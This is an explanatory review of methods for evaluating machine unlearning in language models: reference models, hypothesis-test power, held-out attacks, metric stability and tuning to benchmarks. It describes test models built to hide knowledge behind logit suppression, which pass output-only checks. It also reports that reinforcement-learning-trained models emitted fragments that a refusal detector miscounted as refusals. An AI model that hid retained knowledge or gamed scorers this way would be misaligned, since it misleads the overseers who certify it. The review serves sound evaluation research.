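The reference met all three requirements in only one of 45 combinations of starting model and random seed. It passed the check for leftover knowledge 43 times, but met the limit on damage only 11 times and the limit on lasting damage only 7 times. Even the original model, which had learned the retained facts and unlearned nothing, exceeded the damage limit 41 times, so the limits were too strict. Only three of 820 unlearned models passed the suite, and without the reference this would have looked like a failure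 of the unlearning methods.

Yang and Yeung then based new limits on the reference's scores and the variation between separately trained references. A model passed the revised suite in 15 of the 45 cases, and the result in the other 30 was "uncertified." A suite needs a result like "uncertified" for cases where the evidence doesn't support a pass.

A test also needs enough questions to be able to fail a model. Yang and Yeung's check for leftover knowledge compares a model's losses on m forgotten facts with its losses on n facts it never learned. The smallest p-value the test can produce is

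1 ÷ C(m + n, m).

With four facts of each type, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. But testing 20 models at once with the usual 5% cutoff requires a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, so the check could not have rejected any model, however much knowledge the model retained. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the check rejected 498 of the 820 models. The extra facts take little work to add because they require no changes to the unlearning experiment.

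Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, checked the rest of the testing process for models that handle both images and text. They required the original model to answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget set correctly than the reference. They also looked for duplicate questions, faulty scorers and coding errors, and found that all of these can spoil a test without any warning:

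- One benchmark had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set.
- A lenient scorer gave a model 0.87 when it looked for the correct letter in the replies and 0.84 when it looked for a wrong one.
- Training for only one epoch, a realistic coding error, reduced the gain from memorizing the forget set from 0.31 to 0.02, although the program finished normally.

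A suite for irrecoverability should also include a model that has the knowledge but hides it. Yang and Yeung made such models by subtracting a fixed amount, just before the output, from the scores of words in the answers that were supposed to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the models passed every test that relied only on outputs. Passing these tests may be acceptable for a claim of non-disclosure, but someone with the weights could undo the subtraction.

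### Compare with the reference and with doing nothing

The tester should also run every attack on the reference model, to separate recovered knowledge from guesses and from anything the attack adds. In the main experiments by Khan and colleagues, the reference model answered 77% to 82% of the forget questions correctly, so unlearning that lowered a model's score to 50% would have removed much more than the target required.

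They also compared each unlearned model with the original to see whether unlearning was better than doing nothing. Of the 170 models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set, 132 had moved closer to the reference's accuracy, but 159 had moved farther from the reference in their internal activations. The accuracy result matters more when the concern is what users can see. The activation result is a warning against claiming that an attacker with the weights couldn't tell an unlearned model from the reference, though distance between activations doesn't show how much knowledge someone could recover.

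### Fix the budget in advance

The developer should set the number of questions, replies, search attempts and retraining steps before seeing any results, and report recovery at several points up to those limits. Otherwise a model can look more robust because its testing stopped earlier. The developer should also try several learning rates when retraining, and treat the reference the same way.

The strength of the unlearning must also be comparable across methods. Khan and colleagues ran six methods at three learning rates. On one benchmark, at the lowest rate, the methods with lower forget-set accuracy were generally closer to the reference. At ten times that rate, the order was exactly reversed because the methods had forgotten too much and damaged the models. A comparison at a single learning rate could therefore have favored either end of the ranking.

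Wang and colleagues proposed comparing methods at an equal level of retained performance. They average the weights of the original and unlearned models, adjusting the proportions until retained performance is close to the original. In their example, gradient ascent had removed more knowledge than NPO but retained less performance, and NPO performed better after the adjustment. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also partly restores the original weights, so the developer still has to test the exact model it plans to release.

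### Hold out an attack

A developer wants the suite to predict how well a model will withstand untried attacks. To check whether it does, the developer can hold out one attack that is within the scope of the robustness claim but works differently from the others. After finalizing the rest of the suite and before running the held-out attack, the developer writes down how much of the removed knowledge they expect it to recover.

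Khan and colleagues did something similar by reordering the answer options. They first trained models on several orders so that the models would learn the answers rather than their positions, then unlearned the questions in the original order. On the ScienceQA benchmark, the unlearned models got some questions wrong in the original order but answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, compared with only 6% for the reference. On the MMBench benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%. The plain forget score therefore missed recoverable knowledge on ScienceQA but apparently not on MMBench.

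One correct prediction about one model could be luck. A developer with many unlearned models can leave out whole unlearning methods, as Che and colleagues did, and check whether the suite predicts the results for those methods. If the held-out attack recovers much more knowledge than expected, the developer should add it to the suite and hold out a different attack for the next check.

### Report the weakest result before the average

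The main result should be a profile with a separate score for each attack, followed by the worst case. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, show how much an average can depend on the formula. They scored ten unlearning methods for image-and-text models on forgetting, remaining abilities and robustness, and ranked them by the ordinary mean. The harmonic means and worst scores below come from their published figures:

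| Method | Forgetting | Remaining abilities | Robustness | Mean | Harmonic mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GradDiff** | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | **0.647** | 0.589 | 0.400 |
| **MIP-Editor** | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | **0.647** | **0.612** | 0.451 |
| **UNDIAL** | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.609 | **0.454** |

GradDiff and MIP-Editor, which edits selected neurons, tie on the mean. MIP-Editor wins on the harmonic mean, and UNDIAL wins on the worst score. MIP-Editor and UNDIAL differ by only 0.003 on each of the last two measures, which could easily be noise, so the choice of winner is close to arbitrary.

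A more basic problem is that the forgetting score hardly distinguishes a model that learned the material from one that didn't. The original model scored 0.687 and the reference 0.696. Khan and colleagues rejected the same benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, because their original model answered only 19% of the forget questions correctly, compared with 6% for the reference. The two studies trained their models differently, but both results suggest that models may learn too little of this material for the benchmark to rank removal methods reliably.

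Ranking methods by their worst score can penalize a method for behaving as intended, so every score needs the right target before anyone takes the minimum. In the TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues, SimNPO came first on both kinds of average, but RMU had the highest minimum (0.47 against SimNPO's 0.32). SimNPO's lowest score was for memorization, where it nearly matched the reference model it was supposed to imitate.

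The share of answers recovered by at least one attack is also worth reporting. If three attacks each recover 20% of the answers with no overlap, an attacker who runs all three recovers 60%, while the highest single recovery rate is only 20%.

That highest rate also tends to rise with the number of attacks, even if all the attacks are equally effective. Suppose five attacks each have a true recovery rate of 20%, and the tester tries each on a separate sample of 100 questions. The highest observed rate will be about 25% on average, from sampling error alone. Worst cases are therefore comparable only between models tested with the same attacks and the same number of questions.

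### Testing the metrics themselves

A suite also depends on good metrics. Wang and colleagues judged five metrics by how well scores before an intervention correlated with scores after it. The interventions were jailbreaks, reading answers from the middle layers, further training, and replacing 5% of the tokens at random. Extraction strength was the most stable overall, and ROUGE-L was the least stable under further training. But a high correlation doesn't show that a metric measures knowledge, because a measure of general damage could be just as stable.

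Dorna and colleagues therefore added a test of faithfulness. This is the probability that a randomly chosen model trained with the facts about TOFU's forgotten authors gets a higher knowledge score than a randomly chosen model trained without them. They used their 30 models of each kind. To keep metrics from relying on a particular format, they trained some of the models in the first group on paraphrases or biographies containing the facts, and some in the second group on wrong answers or biographies of celebrities.

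They tested 12 metrics and combined faithfulness with stability under compression and relearning. These five show the main differences:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under compression | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraction strength** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| **Truth ratio** | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| **Probability of a paraphrased answer** | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
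| **ROUGE with a paraphrased answer** | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| **Membership inference from the loss** | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength has the highest overall score of the 12 metrics. The truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer tie at 0.73 with almost opposite strengths, so a tester should choose a metric by the column that matters for the claim. Small differences in faithfulness mean little, because a score of 0.92 would have a margin of error of about 0.07 even if all 60 models were independent.

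The faithfulness test also omits the hardest case, which is a model with hidden knowledge. The 30 models with the knowledge had not undergone unlearning, so a metric can score well without being able to detect hidden knowledge. Adding models built to hide the knowledge, like Yang and Yeung's, would make the test more demanding.

An unstable score may reflect a fault in the unlearning rather than in the metric. If a model's ROUGE score is low before retraining and high afterwards, the metric may have measured the model's replies accurately both times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are hard to separate. A metric that misses knowledge until someone retrains the model is inadequate for claims that the knowledge is irrecoverable, but the later change is no reason to reject it for claims about what the model discloses today.

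### A dispute over the stability formula

Dorna and colleagues penalize a metric only when it shows more knowledge after compression:

stability = score before ÷ score after, with a maximum of 1.

Lee, Kim and Jo, who developed the Unlearning Depth Score, object that a metric can then get full marks for falling when compression damages the model's writing. If a ROUGE score drops from 0.4 to 0.2, its stability is 1. They propose a symmetric formula:

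stability = 1 − |score after − score before| ÷ (score after + score before).

This gives 0.67 for the same drop. For relearning, they use the same form to compare the unlearned model's gain with the reference model's, so a metric scores lower if the unlearned model gains either more or less than the reference.

The later study used the new formula and its own set of 150 models. ROUGE with a paraphrased answer looked moderately stable in the earlier study, with a combined stability of 0.61, but almost useless in the later one, at 0.12. The truth ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.38, while extraction strength rose from 0.79 to 0.86.

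The new formula can't explain all of these changes. It is more lenient about signs of recovered knowledge. When a score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the old formula gives 0.5 and the new one gives 0.67. If the old formula gives an average of q for a set of models, the new one gives at most 2q ÷ (1 + q). Membership inference from the loss had a stability of 0.48 under compression in the earlier study, so changing only the formula could have raised it to at most 0.65, but Lee, Kim and Jo report 0.94.

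The choice of models must therefore also have mattered. For the compression test, Dorna and colleagues used only models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, because compression is most effective at reversing unlearning done at that rate. Lee, Kim and Jo do not describe such a restriction.

The drop for ROUGE may also be due more to the models than to the formula. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute ROUGE's low stability to unlearned models regaining far more during relearning than the reference model learned. If so, the new formula was more lenient for those models and should have raised the score. Applying both formulas to the same models would settle the question.

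A developer worried only about missed knowledge has good reason to penalize only increases in a metric's reading, but someone who wants the reading to stay the same whenever the knowledge is the same should penalize decreases too.

Chen and colleagues similarly evaluated 13 metrics for image-and-text models. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, scored highest at 0.95, followed by ROUGE-L at 0.92. The truth ratio's stability under relearning was 0.99, compared with 0.43 in the study by Dorna and colleagues and 0.23 in the one by Lee, Kim and Jo. Chen and colleagues didn't include extraction strength, and they used MLLMU-Bench, where the original model may have learned little. A ranking of metrics on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another.

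### Tuning to the test

Once a suite is public, developers can tune their methods to it, and scores may improve without better removal. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, show how this can happen with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give replies that earn a high reward. They made models forget well-known subjects from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, using four rewards. One rewarded replies that avoided a list of words, another did the same but discouraged refusals, and a third rewarded refusal. The fourth used a judge model to reward helpful answers about the broader topic that didn't reveal anything specific.

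All four rewards lowered the benchmark's forget score on a 3-billion-parameter model, but the resulting models behaved very differently in a separate audit with new questions. The word-list reward lowered the forget score by 0.32, compared with 0.26 for the refusal reward. Yet about a third of the word-list model's replies in the audit still leaked information through their meaning, while the refusal model typically leaked none. The refusal model rarely said anything useful, whereas the model trained with the judge-based reward gave helpful general answers with about 2% leakage.

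The models could also exploit the scorers. Some larger models trained to refuse produced short fragments about the subject instead, which the refusal detector counted as refusals. Balbastre and colleagues noticed this because their audit used a different judge and questions not used in training.

Choosing between finished models is a milder form of tuning, but it can have similar effects. Chen and colleagues selected the version of each method with the best average score for forgetting and remaining abilities, using the same data as for the reported scores. This tends to make the scores too high, especially for methods with more versions to choose from. They measured robustness only after the selection, so those results are less exposed to this problem.

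Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate because the developer knows exactly which material to remove. This is reasonable for the facts, but much less so for the wording of the test questions. They recognized this problem in TOFU, which tests models on questions used in training, so they switched to paraphrased questions.

Internal measures need the same protection. When Lee, Kim and Jo included the depth score in their selection rule, they chose a different NPO model, whose depth score was 0.20 higher. This may have been a real improvement, but Song and colleagues found that training models to do well on J-Access made them easier to retrain. A developer should therefore confirm any improvement with an attack that was not used in the selection. It also helps to keep some question wordings and one judge private, and to report how many versions the developer tried.

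### Two example suites

The two example suites below apply these steps to different situations. They are not published standards, and their numbers would depend on the case.

| | Hazardous knowledge, public weights | One person's data, access by queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Recovering the knowledge takes as much retraining as teaching it to a model that never had it | 1,000 questions are no more likely to reveal a private fact, or its removal, than with a model that never saw the data |
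| **Attacker's access** | Can retrain, compress and alter the model | Sees only text replies |
| **Main tests** | Retraining on related text without the test answers, with a judge scoring written replies; attacks on the activations, scored by the probability of each answer | Repeated sampling, with an exact search for the private detail; adaptive questions, with a judge and human checks; a comparison of reply patterns with the reference |
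| **Models with known status** | The original, a model trained on filtered text, and one that hides the knowledge | The original, a model trained without the person's data, and one that always says "I don't know" about the person |
| **Reference** | The model trained on filtered text | Several models trained without the person's data |
| **Budget** | Up to 10,000 retraining steps at several learning rates | 1,000 replies per fact for each attack |
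| **Held-out attack** | Retraining on text in another language | Indirect questions that don't name the person |
| **Main result** | Highest recovery at each budget, and the share of answers recovered by any attack | A result for each private fact, and a separate result for signs of removal |

No removal method can stop someone from teaching a model hazardous knowledge again from outside sources. A claim to have removed it is therefore about how much of a head start the released model gives an attacker. If the reference model needs 5,000 training steps to reach a dangerous level and the unlearned model needs 500, the attacker saves 4,500 steps. Comparing the models only after 10,000 steps, when both might score the same, would hide this difference.

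For the person's data, the model that always answers "I don't know" can be used to check the suite. It should pass the non-disclosure tests but fail the comparison with the reference. If it passes both, the suite can't detect the traces that removal leaves.

The company can also test the model with more access than its attacker has. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the chance of a leak in 1,000 replies is below 5%. The leak rate per reply would then have to be below about 0.005%. To show this by sampling alone, the company would need to sample about 58,000 replies for each private fact and find no leaks. With the weights, it can compute the probability of a few sentences that reveal the fact. If these probabilities add up to more than about 0.005%, the model fails without any sampling. A low total doesn't prove that the model is safe, because other sentences could reveal the same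 fact.

Dorna and colleagues recommend saving retraining and compression tests for a final audit before release, since they take more compute and require the model's weights. During development, metrics that take less compute can narrow down the candidates.

Sometimes no reference exists. Lee, Kim and Jo found that a simpler version of their depth score, which doesn't use a reference, ranked their 150 TOFU models almost identically to the full version, with a rank correlation of 0.994. A developer could use the simpler score to choose the best of several candidates, but without a reference there is no threshold for passing, so the developer couldn't certify that the chosen model matches one that never learned the material.
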